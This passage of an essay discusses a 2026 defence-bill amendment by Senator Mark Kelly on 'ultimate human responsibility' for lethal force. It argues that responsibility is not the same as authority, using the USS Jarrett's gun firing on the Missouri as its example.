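Legislators are also trying other words. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the 2026 defence bill meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But a person can be held responsible for force without having had authority over it. The Navy could have held the Jarrett's captain responsible for every round that hit the Missouri, even if nobody aboard had time to stop the gun.
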